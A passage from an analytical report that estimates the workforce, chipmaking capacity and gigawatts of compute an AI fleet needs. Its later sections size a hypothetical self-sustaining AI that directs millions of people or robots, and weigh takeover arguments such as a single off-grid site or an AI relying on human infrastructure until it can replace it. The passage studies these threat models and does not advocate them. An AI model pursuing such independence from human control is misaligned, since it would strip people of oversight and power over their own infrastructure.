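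A solar site with panels that follow the sun could need nearly 60,000 person-years per gigawatt, assuming the high values for everything else. Such a site needs few operators, so solar power may reduce o while greatly increasing b.

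## The chipmaking workforce behind replacement and growth

Making the chips and servers for a new gigawatt probably takes around 15,000 person-years (c in the workforce formula), less labor than building the site and its power supply. But the industry needs a minimum workforce, F, of hundreds of thousands of people before it can make any advanced chips. For a small fleet, F matters far more than c, which alone would suggest that a few tens of thousands of workers could replace the fleet's worn-out chips.

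### From the rack back to the mine

Workers at assembly plants build server racks by installing circuit boards, cables, power supplies and coolant plates. The GPUs on those boards come from packaging plants, which join processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base. Packaging was once the main bottleneck for AI chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes this bottleneck as easing, partly because companies such as ASE and Amkor can do some of TSMC's packaging work.

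Separate factories, called fabs, make the processors and the memory. Both kinds of fab start with wafers, polished discs of silicon 12 inches across. Machines add thin layers of material to each wafer and etch them into patterns over thousands of steps. To draw a pattern, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. A lithography machine then projects light onto the coated wafer using a mask, which works like a stencil. The finest patterns need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

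An EUV machine fires lasers at tiny droplets of tin, which give off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss direct the light to the wafer. The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that moves the mask from Connecticut, and the other main parts from Europe. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives its number of suppliers as 5,100. Zeiss is the hardest to replace, and longform.social reports that ASML had lent it €1.9 billion by the end of 2025 to pay for expansion.

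Fabs also use up materials every day. TSMC groups its main materials into raw wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing supplies, and lists five suppliers for each group. The supply chain also includes refineries and mines, some of them concentrated in a few countries. The blogger dnhkng notes in *The Silicon Leash* that Ukraine supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon before 2022, and that China does 85 to 90 percent of rare earth processing.

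### Wafers and lithography machines per gigawatt

The best public estimate of what a gigawatt requires comes from Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. He gave figures for Nvidia's Rubin generation of GPUs in a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. The labels "3-nanometer" and "5-nanometer" name generations of chip technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

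| | For 1 GW of Rubin chips | For 2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer wafers | 55,000 | 110,000 |
| 5-nanometer wafers | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Memory wafers | 170,000 | 340,000 |
| EUV exposures of a whole wafer | about 2 million | about 4 million |
| EUV machines working for a year | 3.5 | 7 |

The number of EUV machines needed depends on the number of exposures. A 3-nanometer wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of which use EUV, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million EUV exposures. The other wafers need roughly five each, which adds about 0.9 million. One machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so it can make about 590,000 exposures a year. Two million exposures take 3.4 machines, which Dylan Patel rounds to three and a half.

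As a rough check, Chiam and colleagues, who also work at SemiAnalysis, estimate that a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometer wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 could make about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. At that rate, the 55,000 wafers for each gigawatt would yield about 350,000 GPUs, or 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the servers and cooling. That is plausible for chips that draw more power than earlier generations. If the gigawatt refers to IT power, the wafer and machine counts per gigawatt of facility power would be about 20 to 30 percent lower.

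EUV machines cost little compared with the data centers that use the chips they make. Making a gigawatt of Rubin chips a year takes about three and a half machines. Dylan Patel puts their cost at $1.2 billion and that of a gigawatt data center at about $50 billion. The world has 250 to 300 EUV machines in use, enough for 70 to 85 GW of Rubin chips a year if they made nothing else.

### How many people the main companies employ

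TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025. The Korean memory maker SK hynix had about 34,500, according to Financial News (2026). For its American competitor Micron, Morningstar's *Micron Technology Inc* lists 61,000, and another Morningstar listing, apparently from a year earlier, lists 53,000. Samsung's chip division employs very roughly 75,000 people, and ASML about 44,000.

These five companies employ about 305,000 people. The total excludes other makers of chip machinery, such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, and all material suppliers. It also includes many people whose work has nothing to do with AI. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, and Micron and SK hynix also make flash memory for storage drives.

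These jobs take far more schooling than most in a data center. TSMC employs 44,690 people it calls professionals and 24,917 technicians. More than half of its staff have a master's degree or a doctorate.

### Labor in proportion to output

One way to estimate the number of chipmaking workers behind AI is to assign it the same share of workers as its share of output. TSMC can produce more than 17 million wafers a year, or about 190 per employee. At that rate, the 61,000 processor wafers for a gigawatt take about 325 person-years. But a 3-nanometer wafer surely takes more work than an older one. If labor rises in proportion to price and a 3-nanometer wafer sells for $20,000, nearly three times TSMC's average revenue per wafer, the total is about 900 person-years.

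Memory takes somewhat more workers. If SK hynix makes 6 million memory wafers a year, 170,000 of them would take about 1,000 of its employees. The same calculation for Micron, assuming 4 million wafers a year, gives about 2,600 employees. Both figures are a little high because they include the staff who make flash memory.

The labor for machines and materials is harder to estimate. ASML's share is small. Even if all its employees worked on EUV, 3.5 of 300 EUV machines would correspond to about 500 of them. The table is based on the assumption that all makers of machines and materials together need half as many people as the chip factories in the low case, the same number in the middle case and twice as many in the high case.

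Assembling the servers probably takes the most people. If boards, cables, switches, power supplies and assembly cost $5 billion per gigawatt, and factories sell $500,000 of goods per worker a year, this work takes 10,000 person-years per gigawatt, with a low case of 5,000 and a high case of 20,000.

| Person-years per GW | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and packaging | 300 | 900 | 1,500 |
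| Memory | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Chip machinery and materials | 650 | 2,400 | 8,000 |
| Servers, boards and networks | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| **Total (c), rounded** | **7,000** | **15,000** | **30,000** |

A calculation from sales gives a higher number. Worldwide chip sales reached $793 billion in 2025, and AI chips made up nearly a third, according to Gartner figures in AJP's *SK hynix determined to defend lead through talent and HBM investment*. If the industry employs 2 million people and labor is proportional to sales, AI chips account for about 650,000 of them. Epoch AI's total for all AI chips sold through 2025 is 30 GW. With that total doubling each year, about 15 GW was new in 2025, which gives about 43,000 person-years per gigawatt. The true number is probably well below that, because AI chips have unusually high profit margins, so a dollar of AI chip sales pays for less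 labor than a dollar of other chip sales.

Powering the fabs adds few workers. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC uses nearly 10 percent of Taiwan's electricity, or about 3 GW on average. If the processors for one gigawatt of AI compute account for 1 percent of TSMC's work, making them takes about 30 MW for a year.

### Who has to be there for a single chip

The proportional count assumes that a company can shrink its staff in proportion to its output. A fab that makes one percent as many wafers still needs somebody for every type of machine on every shift. It also needs all the same chemicals, and each chemical plant has its own crew.

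If each EUV machine lasts 20 years, keeping only seven in use would require a new one about every three years. ASML now makes about 70 a year. Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the optics, all of them highly specialized. Making one machine every three years would leave most of them idle, but if Zeiss dismissed them, nobody could make the next set of mirrors.

Suppliers can also fail when orders fall. According to dnhkng, a fab typically breaks even at about 70 percent of capacity and can't survive for long below 50 to 60 percent. A company that makes photoresist for cars and medical devices as well as AI chips might drop the product if the other customers disappeared. An owner who didn't care about profit could keep an underused plant open, but would still need its workers.

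Nobody seems to have published a careful count of F, so the table gives two rough estimates. The first is for a stripped-down chain with one processor fab and one memory fab, each with a thousand round-the-clock posts. At five people per post, the fabs alone need 10,000 people. The second keeps TSMC, SK hynix and the machinery makers at their present size. The first estimate assumes that 20 people at each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers are essential, and the second assumes 100. The remaining entries are guesses.

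| People needed | Stripped-down chain | Main companies at present size |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| Makers of chip machinery | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Suppliers of machine parts | 100,000 | 510,000 |
| Materials, servers, mining and transport | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| **Total (F), rounded** | **200,000** | **1,000,000** |

Neither version includes the rest of the economy that supports these workers. Including it could raise F to tens of millions, which is Lee's estimate for a society in which an AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough, but only if millions of robots do most of the physical work. So 20 million is a reasonable high estimate for F while people still do that work.

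### A constant fleet of 10 GW

If chips last five years, keeping a fleet at 10 GW takes 2 GW of new chips each year. Making them occupies about 7 of the world's 300 EUV machines, or just over 2 percent. It also uses 110,000 3-nanometer wafers, which is at most a tenth of TSMC's 3-nanometer output. Chiam and colleagues expect just under 60 percent of that output to go to AI in 2026, which leaves about 40 percent for other uses. Smartphones alone take 437,000 wafers, so the total must be at least 1.1 million.

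At 15,000 person-years per gigawatt, making chips for two gigawatts a year takes 30,000 chipmakers. The minimum workforce is 7 to 33 times as large, even without the high case, so supplying the fleet requires 200,000 to a million people, most of whom would have little to do. Operating the same fleet requires only about 12,500 people.

AI companies now share this minimum with other chip buyers, but that sharing is declining at the leading edge. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers to rise to 86 percent in 2027, partly because phone makers are moving to newer technology. Suppliers of chemicals and machine parts still serve many customers outside AI.

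The minimum workforce is smaller over a few years than over decades. If a fleet needs seven EUV machines at a time, about 290 others could serve as spares or sources of parts, so it might go a long time without any new ones. ASML's factory workers and most of its suppliers could then be absent for years before production stopped. Service engineers would still be needed, as would the makers of supplies that fabs can't stockpile, such as photoresist, which usually keeps for only about a year.

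### Growth at the chip factories

A 10 GW fleet that grows by 20 percent a year needs 4 GW of new chips each year, compared with 2 GW if it doesn't grow. The proportional count of chipmakers rises from 30,000 to 60,000, which is still far below the minimum, so growth adds construction workers but hardly any chipmakers.

The minimum matters until the fleet is much larger. With F at 200,000, it stops mattering at about 67 GW if the fleet stays the same size and 33 GW if it grows by 20 percent a year. With F at a million, it stops mattering at about 330 GW and 170 GW, respectively.

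Recent hiring also suggests that chip output can grow faster than staff. TSMC's revenue rose by 32 percent in 2025, while its workforce rose by 8 percent. Part of the rise in revenue came from higher prices and a shift to more expensive chips, so the number of chips per employee rose less than revenue per employee. TSMC hired more than 9,200 people and grew by about 6,700, so roughly a quarter of the new employees replaced people who left. SK hynix hired 3,201 people in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, according to Financial News' *SK Hynix has a turnover rate of 0.9% despite hiring 3,200 people* (2026).

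The industry is now growing too fast to rely on its existing fabs. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, mainly because it lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where the machines stand. Dylan Patel says a new fab takes two to three years to build. If a fab costs $20 billion and a third of that goes to construction, building it takes about 32,000 person-years at Georgia's rate of 4.75 jobs per million dollars of construction spending. A fab that makes 300,000 wafers a year could supply processors for more than 5 GW a year, so each additional gigawatt of yearly output requires about 6,000 person-years of construction, not counting memory fabs.

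ASML's output of EUV machines would eventually limit growth as well. Dylan Patel expects the company to make 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total in use to about 700. That would be enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else.

### Older chips and simpler supply chains

A fleet could do without EUV machines by using older chips. Nvidia's A100 is made on a 7-nanometer process, and a fab can make such chips with older lithography machines by exposing each layer several times. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the interview that using older chips might not sacrifice much performance, because Nvidia's B100 does only about three times as many 16-bit calculations per second as the A100, and part of that gain comes from better design.

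Dylan Patel replied that the comparison leaves out most of the difference. Rubin does about 5,000 trillion such calculations per second, compared with 312 trillion for the A100, and Nvidia designed it mainly for less precise arithmetic, at which it is faster still. Large models also run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip, about one terabyte per second between chips in a rack, and a tenth of that between racks. With less capable chips, more of the data has to take the slower routes. On two Chinese models at 100 tokens (word fragments) per second, Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about 20 times as well as the previous generation, Hopper, though both use similar manufacturing technology. A new 7-nanometer design could copy some, but not all, of the improvements behind that gap.

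Power use is easier to estimate. An A100 draws 400 watts, or nearly 1 kilowatt with its share of the server and cooling, by Epoch AI's ratio. It does about 320 trillion calculations per second per kilowatt, while Rubin does about 1,800 trillion. Nvidia's V100, the generation before the A100, does roughly half as much per watt.

A fleet of A100s would need more than 50 GW to match 10 GW of Rubin chips. The extra 40 GW would take about 50,000 more operating workers and a million person-years of construction, using the middle values for each. The fleet would not need the people who make EUV machines, probably some tens of thousands, but it would still need the older lithography machines. All of China's 7-nanometer production uses machines from ASML, although Dylan Patel expects China to make its own by 2030. Older chips are therefore a poor choice for a fleet that needs as much computing as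 10 GW of Rubin chips provide, but they might suit one that needs only a tenth as much.

Replacing high-bandwidth memory with ordinary memory would also simplify chipmaking. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, according to Chiam and colleagues, and technicians have to stack it and package it next to the processor. Ordinary memory delivers data more slowly, so the processors would spend more time idle. Tesla's Dojo, a wafer-sized package of 25 chips, had no high-bandwidth memory. Dylan Patel considers Dojo excellent for older image-recognition models but badly suited to transformers, the type of model behind chatbots.

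The easiest simplification is to stop developing new chips. TSMC used 305 technologies in 2025 and spent 6.5 percent of its revenue on research. Making the same few chips year after year would remove the need for most of that research and most chip designers. The fleet would miss future gains in efficiency, but its current power needs wouldn't rise.

### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

A replacement workforce of the right size might still be unable to make chips. Lee asks Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings on a particular machine prevent a particular problem.

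Samsung's experience suggests that this knowledge is hard to copy. Samsung uses the same ASML machines as TSMC, but dnhkng reports that only about half of its 3-nanometer chips work, compared with over 90 percent of TSMC's. These figures are rough because neither company publishes them. TSMC also brought engineers for its Arizona fab to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training, according to the same post. In TSMC's staff development model, 70 percent of learning comes from experience and only 10 percent from courses.

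On the other hand, TSMC writes down a lot. Its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, and it is turning years of manufacturing experience into standard software procedures. Its employees have worked there an average of 8.9 years, so many of them learned the work fairly recently from colleagues, who would be gone in Lee's scenario.

The first of Cotra's two replies is that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese experts' work is profitable. Lee doubts that the profit would be large if it came only from saving salaries. The shortage of cleanroom space supports his view in the short run, since replacing the staff of a full fab wouldn't create room for more machines. But Lee agrees that building more fabs would be profitable, and TSMC has to transfer its knowledge to new sites in Arizona, Japan and Germany anyway.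 TSMC already uses machine learning to detect faults and analyze why chips fail, which gives future systems something to learn from.

Cotra's second reply is that AI systems may learn well enough to do without the experts. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The physical process would limit how fast they learn, because an advanced wafer takes about three months to pass through a fab. Many experiments can run at once, and engineers can test single steps much faster, but a mistake that shows up only in the finished chip takes months to discover.

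A small fleet could tolerate fairly low chip yields. If half the chips worked instead of 90 percent, the 10 GW fleet would need about 13 EUV machines a year instead of 7, and the world has more than enough. Getting from no working chips to half is harder. ASML had EUV machines working in some form in the early 2010s but took another five to seven years to get them into mass production, even with all its experts and suppliers in place. In Lee's scenario, thousands of suppliers would have to relearn their work at the same time while depending on others that hadn't finished. "Decades" may be too pessimistic for AI systems with complete records and working machines, but several years seems optimistic. Until AI systems have learned this work, many of the 200,000 or one million workers in F have to be the people who do these jobs now.

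## How many gigawatts a self-sustaining AI would need

The power a self-sustaining AI would need depends mainly on how much thinking it has to do. An AI that planned the work of its supply chain and left the details to experienced people might need only about 30 megawatts. Guiding ten million workers or robots by live video might take 7 gigawatts, and research on better models might take another 4 gigawatts. These estimates assume the chips and models of 2025. The estimates for planning and for live guidance could each be too high or too low by more than a factor of ten.

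They cover the computing fleet, including its cooling and losses. The factories, mines and robots that support it would need electricity of their own.

### From chips to digital workers

A digital worker is the amount of AI computation that does as much work in a day as one person, on tasks the AI can do. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI had enough chips for about 7 million digital workers in autumn 2025. The estimate is the number of tokens the company's models could process in a day, divided by the number needed to do one person's daily work.

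OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the time and used 44 percent of them, or 480,000, for inference. Chips that serve users run far below their peak speed. At 5 to 30 percent of peak, these could do around 10^25 calculations a day. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, thinks GPT-5 used 50 billion to 300 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token. At two calculations per parameter, each token took 100 billion to 600 billion calculations, so the chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

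Usage figures give a similar result. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. The median of the two methods together is 19 trillion.

It is harder to decide how many tokens equal a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million digital workers, but only if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. On software tasks from a METR study, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 million to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could deploy 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers.

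Denain and colleagues combine both approaches because the exchange rate varies widely by task. For example, GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take. Their 90 percent interval runs from 400,000 to 300 million workers.

### Digital workers per gigawatt

Epoch AI gives no figure per gigawatt, so the one below is a new calculation from its numbers. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) interprets this as most likely IT power and converts it to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The 480,000 H100-equivalents used for inference are 28 percent of that total, or about 0.5 GW. Seven million digital workers on 0.5 GW is about 13 million per gigawatt of IT power, with an interval of 0.8 million to 570 million.

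Facility power is 20 to 40 percent higher than IT power, so a gigawatt of facility power supports about 10 million digital workers, with an interval of 0.6 million to 440 million. The cases below use these figures.

The type of chip matters much less than the number of tokens per task. If all 480,000 H100-equivalents had been actual H100s, they would have drawn 0.7 GW of IT power, which works out to 10 million workers per gigawatt. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would have drawn 0.4 GW while providing the same compute, or about 18 million workers per gigawatt.

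In *Compute as People*, Milkweed uses current prices to estimate that an H100 does an hour of expert labor in half an hour, again on tasks that models can already do. An H100 running all day would do 48 hours of work, or six working days, so OpenAI's inference chips would do the work of about 3 million people. That is less than half of Epoch AI's median but well within its interval.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) gives a much lower figure of 6.8 million AI workers on all the world's chips in early 2026. It assumes an ordinary number of tokens per worker, 57.6 million a month or 2.9 million per working day. But one of its methods calculates how many workers AI companies' revenue of roughly $90 billion a year would pay for. This measures what customers buy, and an AI that used the chips for its own purposes wouldn't have to sell anything.

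Better data on tokens would narrow the interval more than better data on chips. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* also says the number of tokens per unit of useful work is poorly measured, and points out that energy would be a much weaker constraint if that number were low.

### Why brain-based estimates are so much higher

An older method divides the available computation by the amount a human brain performs. If a brain does 10^15 calculations a second, OpenAI's inference chips could run only about 100,000 AI workers, one-seventieth of Epoch AI's median. Counting the brain's computation only during an eight-hour workday, rather than all 24 hours, raises the result to about 350,000. The remaining factor of 20 comes from assuming that an AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same job.

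Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that the brain does far more than 10^15 calculations a second. Cotra used that figure in a 2020 report, and it comes from 10^15 synapses each firing about once a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply it by about 1,000 because researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one real neuron, and by another 100 because a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire. The result is 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second.

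They then assume, optimistically in their view, that an AI worker could manage with only 10^16 to 10^18. They calculate that AI doing a tenth of the world's work, equal to that of about 500 million people, would need 3,000 to 300,000 gigawatt-sized power plants with 2023 chips, or 30 to 3,000 with hypothetical chips 100 times as efficient.

| Method | Calculations per second for each worker | Workers per GW of facility power |
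|---|---|---|
| Tokens, Denain and colleagues | 5 × 10^13 | 10 million |
| Brain at 10^15 | 10^15 | 150,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 chips | 10^16 to 10^18 | 1,700 to 170,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, chips 100 times as efficient | 10^16 to 10^18 | 170,000 to 17 million |

Part of the difference in the totals comes from the size of the workforce. At 10 million digital workers per gigawatt, 500 million would need 50 GW. The rest comes from the computation per worker, which is 200 times lower in Epoch AI's estimate than in the 2023 paper's most optimistic case.

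For work on a screen, AI models have needed far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain-based estimate suggested. They calculated that an AI as computationally demanding as a brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run, and gave a 16 percent chance that the cost would fall below their target of $25 by 2043. By 2025, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10. Better chips explain little of this difference, since OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had only about 1.4 times as much computing capacity per watt as the paper assumed for H100s.

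However, the paper's threshold was nearly all valuable work, including physical work and skills that take people years to learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave separate odds for robots and for fast learning, and an AI's ability to debug code cheaply doesn't establish either. A digital worker that repairs pumps could need much more computation than one that writes code.

### A planning core

In the least demanding case, people who know their jobs keep doing them, while the AI decides what to make, orders parts, schedules repairs and deals with unusual problems. Suppose the AI's share of the work takes 300,000 digital workers, about as many as the number of people TSMC, SK hynix, Micron, Samsung's chip division and ASML together employ across all roles.

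At 10 million per gigawatt, they need 30 megawatts, or about 200 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The interval runs from under 1 megawatt to 500 megawatts, and even at the upper end the planning core would fit into one large data center.

### Ten million bodies

Suppose the AI directs ten million bodies, which could be people, robots or a mix. That number is between the larger count of the chip supply chain, one million people, and the estimate that includes the surrounding economy, 20 million. If each body needs one digital worker to think for it and send it instructions in words, the digital workers need 1 GW in total, with an interval of 0.02 to 17 GW.

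Lee imagined people with cameras and earpieces, so the AI would also have to watch what they do. There seems to be no published estimate of the computation this takes, so the video figures here are assumptions. If a large model processes two frames a second at 250 tokens each, an eight-hour shift comes to 14.4 million tokens. Epoch AI's medians imply 2.7 million tokens a day for each digital worker, so watching one person would take about as many tokens as five digital workers.

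Robots also need a model that turns instructions into movements. A control model with 5 billion parameters that processes 300 tokens ten times a second does 3 × 10^13 calculations a second, a little over half as many as a digital worker. This brings each robot's total to about seven digital workers' worth of computation, so ten million robots need about 7 GW. If the uncertainty about digital workers applies to the whole amount, the interval is 0.2 to 120 GW.

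The AI could avoid using most of this power. An electrician doesn't need constant supervision, so a small model could monitor the video and call the large one only when something looked wrong. If people did the work and the AI watched a tenth of each shift, supervising ten million workers would take about 1.5 GW. Robots could also carry their own chips, which would reduce the load on data centers, although factories would still have to make and replace those chips.

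The power requirement could be higher depending on when the robots work. Epoch AI's method spreads the work over 24 hours. An AI can plan at night, but it can guide a robot only while the robot is working. If all ten million robots worked the same eight hours, the fleet would need about 21 GW. Running them in shifts around the clock or spreading them across time zones would avoid this increase.

The robots would also use power. If each drew half a kilowatt, which is another assumption, ten million working at once would draw 5 GW.

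A larger fleet needs more workers to maintain it, and directing them takes more computation, but this adds very little to the total. A gigawatt takes about 1,250 people to operate, plus a few thousand to replace equipment that wears out. Even with live video, the same gigawatt could direct about 1.4 million bodies, or about 80,000 at the bottom of the interval.

### Adding frontier research

The AI might also want to develop better models, especially if it still had to learn how to make chips or control robots well. The leading developers' power use indicates how much frontier research takes today. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If each uses half of that for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, that research will take nearly 3 GW of IT power per company, or about 4 GW of facility power.

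| What the AI does | Middle estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, with 300,000 digital workers | 0.03 GW | 0.0007 to 0.5 GW |
| Directs ten million bodies in words | 1 GW | 0.02 to 17 GW |
| Directs ten million robots with live video | 7 GW | 0.2 to 120 GW |
| Directs the robots and does frontier research | 11 GW | 4 to 120 GW |

The power used for research is the easiest part to adjust. Ostrovsky writes that training a frontier model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, but competition drives much of that trend. An AI without competitors could train smaller models or wait longer for results.

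### The world's AI fleet today

Two published totals for the power draw of the world's AI chips differ by a factor of three because only one includes supporting equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says the chips alone would draw over 10 GW. The 30 GW figure, for all chips sold through 2025, multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to include servers, networks, cooling and other equipment. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) cites a Stanford study that attributes 11.8 GW of a 29.6 GW total to the chips. IT power falls between the two, at about 21 GW by Epoch AI's ratios for recent Nvidia hardware.

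The 30 GW also includes chips that were not yet running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but if installation takes three months, only about 16 million were running, or roughly 24 GW. Data centers also use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

The fleet has grown a lot since then. In late November 2026, Epoch AI tracked 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. It estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. If the other sites use the same amount of power per unit of computing capacity, the world total is about 44 GW of facility power, with a range of 26 to 68 GW.

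On the middle estimate, the world therefore already has about four times the power that the most demanding of the four cases needs. At the top of the interval, 120 GW, that case would need nearly three times today's fleet. That much capacity might exist within a few years, since Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 370 GW by 2031.

Single sites are also getting close. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis overtook New Carlisle in November to become the largest. It has 1.246 GW of IT power, or about 1.7 GW of facility power at Epoch AI's usual ratio for such sites, and computing capacity equal to 1.475 million H100s. If all its chips ran inference as productively as OpenAI's did in 2025, Colossus 2 could support about 20 million digital workers. It could direct ten million bodies using verbal instructions, or about 3 million robots using live video.

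Newer chips will reduce the power each case needs. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, enough for nearly 8 million robots with live video. Its projected IT power is 1.6 GW, which would give it about 2.5 times the computing capacity per watt of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. On chips like these, ten million robots would need about 3 GW instead of 7 GW. The saving would disappear if the AI used larger models or longer reasoning.

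### Whether one site would be enough

Some people who worry about AI takeover argue that an AI would need only one data center with its own power supply. A single site needs much simpler infrastructure than a national grid, and solar panels or a reactor can run for a long time without deliveries. Developers are already planning sites that could operate this way. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), the largest proposals still include fully off-grid power generation. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. On the middle estimates, one plant of that size could supply every case in the table except frontier research.

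An AI more capable than people might also need far fewer digital workers than these cases assume. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, doubts that one running copy of an AI is comparable to one person. It estimates that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. It also argues that quantity is rarely the obstacle, because once computers can do something at all, they can soon do it on a huge scale.

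These arguments make a good case that one site could supply enough compute for the thinking. But at the low end of the interval, a site like Colossus 2 would support only about a million digital workers, enough for the planning core but not for ten million bodies. The interval also covers only tasks that models could do in 2025. If an AI can't work out why a fab's chips keep failing, running ten times as many copies may not help.

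Putting everything on one site also creates risks that a larger fleet doesn't have. A fire, a tornado or a fault in the main switchgear could stop all the AI's work at once, including directing the people or robots who would make the repairs. A second site elsewhere would avoid this but double the power needed.

The robot bodies would still be spread across mines, factories and power plants around the world, so the site would depend on cables, phone networks or satellites that other workers maintain. Distance would also delay live control. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back, which is as long as the time between commands for a robot that receives ten a second. Robots that far away would need their own chips for quick movements.

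The supply chain is a bigger problem. Even a single site would need the stripped-down chipmaking chain of about 200,000 people, or it would lose half its capacity in about eight years. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that an AI could use human infrastructure until it developed something better. Until then, the site would not be self-sufficient, because the AI would still depend on the people who run that infrastructure.

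## Workforce totals under each scenario

A 10 GW fleet needs about 12,500 people while its existing chips last, and about a million once workers have to make replacements. Doubling the fleet in a year takes roughly another 250,000 people. These totals exclude the people who feed, house and provide medical care for the workers. Including them could multiply the totals by two to twenty.

### One full calculation

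Suppose a 10 GW fleet doubles in a year, so the growth rate (g) is 1. The middle estimates are 1,250 operating workers per gigawatt (o), 25,000 person-years to build each gigawatt of sites and power supply (b), and 15,000 person-years to make the chips and servers for each gigawatt (c). A fifth of the chips need replacing each year (r). Assuming buildings and power equipment last 25 years on average, 4 percent of them need replacing each year (d).

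The supply-chain minimum, F, is one million workers, enough to keep the main chip companies at their present size. A stripped-down chain of 200,000 workers might be enough, but nobody has shown that it would work.

- Operating the fleet takes 1,250 × 10 = 12,500 people.
- Building takes 25,000 × (0.04 + 1) × 10 = 260,000 people.
- Making chips and servers takes 15,000 × (0.2 + 1) × 10 = 180,000 people in proportion to output. This is less than F, so the formula uses one million.

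The total is about 1.27 million.

Of the 12,500 operating workers, 8,000 work in the data centers and 4,500 run the gas plants and supply their fuel. At Latitude Media's benchmark for highly automated campuses, the data centers would need 2,500 to 4,000 workers.

The building figure is more than twice the roughly 110,000 person-years that CSIS's rates imply for ten new gigawatts, excluding chipmaking. The middle estimate adds 100,000 person-years in the factories that make transformers, turbines and chillers, and it allows more hours on site because Abilene took more than those rates would predict.

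A fleet that kept doubling every year would need about 520,000 builders in the second year and a million in the third. It would also outgrow the chip factories, which the formula takes as given. A fleet starting at 10 GW would need 12 GW of new chips in the first year and 24 GW in the second. Adding that 12 GW of yearly output would take 72,000 person-years of fab construction, at 6,000 person-years per gigawatt, not counting memory fabs.

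### Totals for 1, 10 and 30 GW

One gigawatt is roughly the size of a large single site. Ten gigawatts exceeds what five of the leading developers together used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI total 6.1 million H100-equivalents. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing capacity, these would draw about 6.7 GW, before cooling and losses. Thirty gigawatts would run all the AI chips sold through 2025.

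The table gives the middle estimate for each case, with the range in brackets.

| Fleet | Run-down | Constant | Growing by 20 percent a year | Doubling in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1,250 (400 to 3,500) | 1.00 million (0.20 to 1.00) | 1.01 million (0.20 to 1.01) | 1.03 million (0.21 to 1.04) |
| 10 GW | 12,500 (4,000 to 35,000) | 1.02 million (0.21 to 1.05) | 1.07 million (0.23 to 1.12) | 1.27 million (0.33 to 1.40) |
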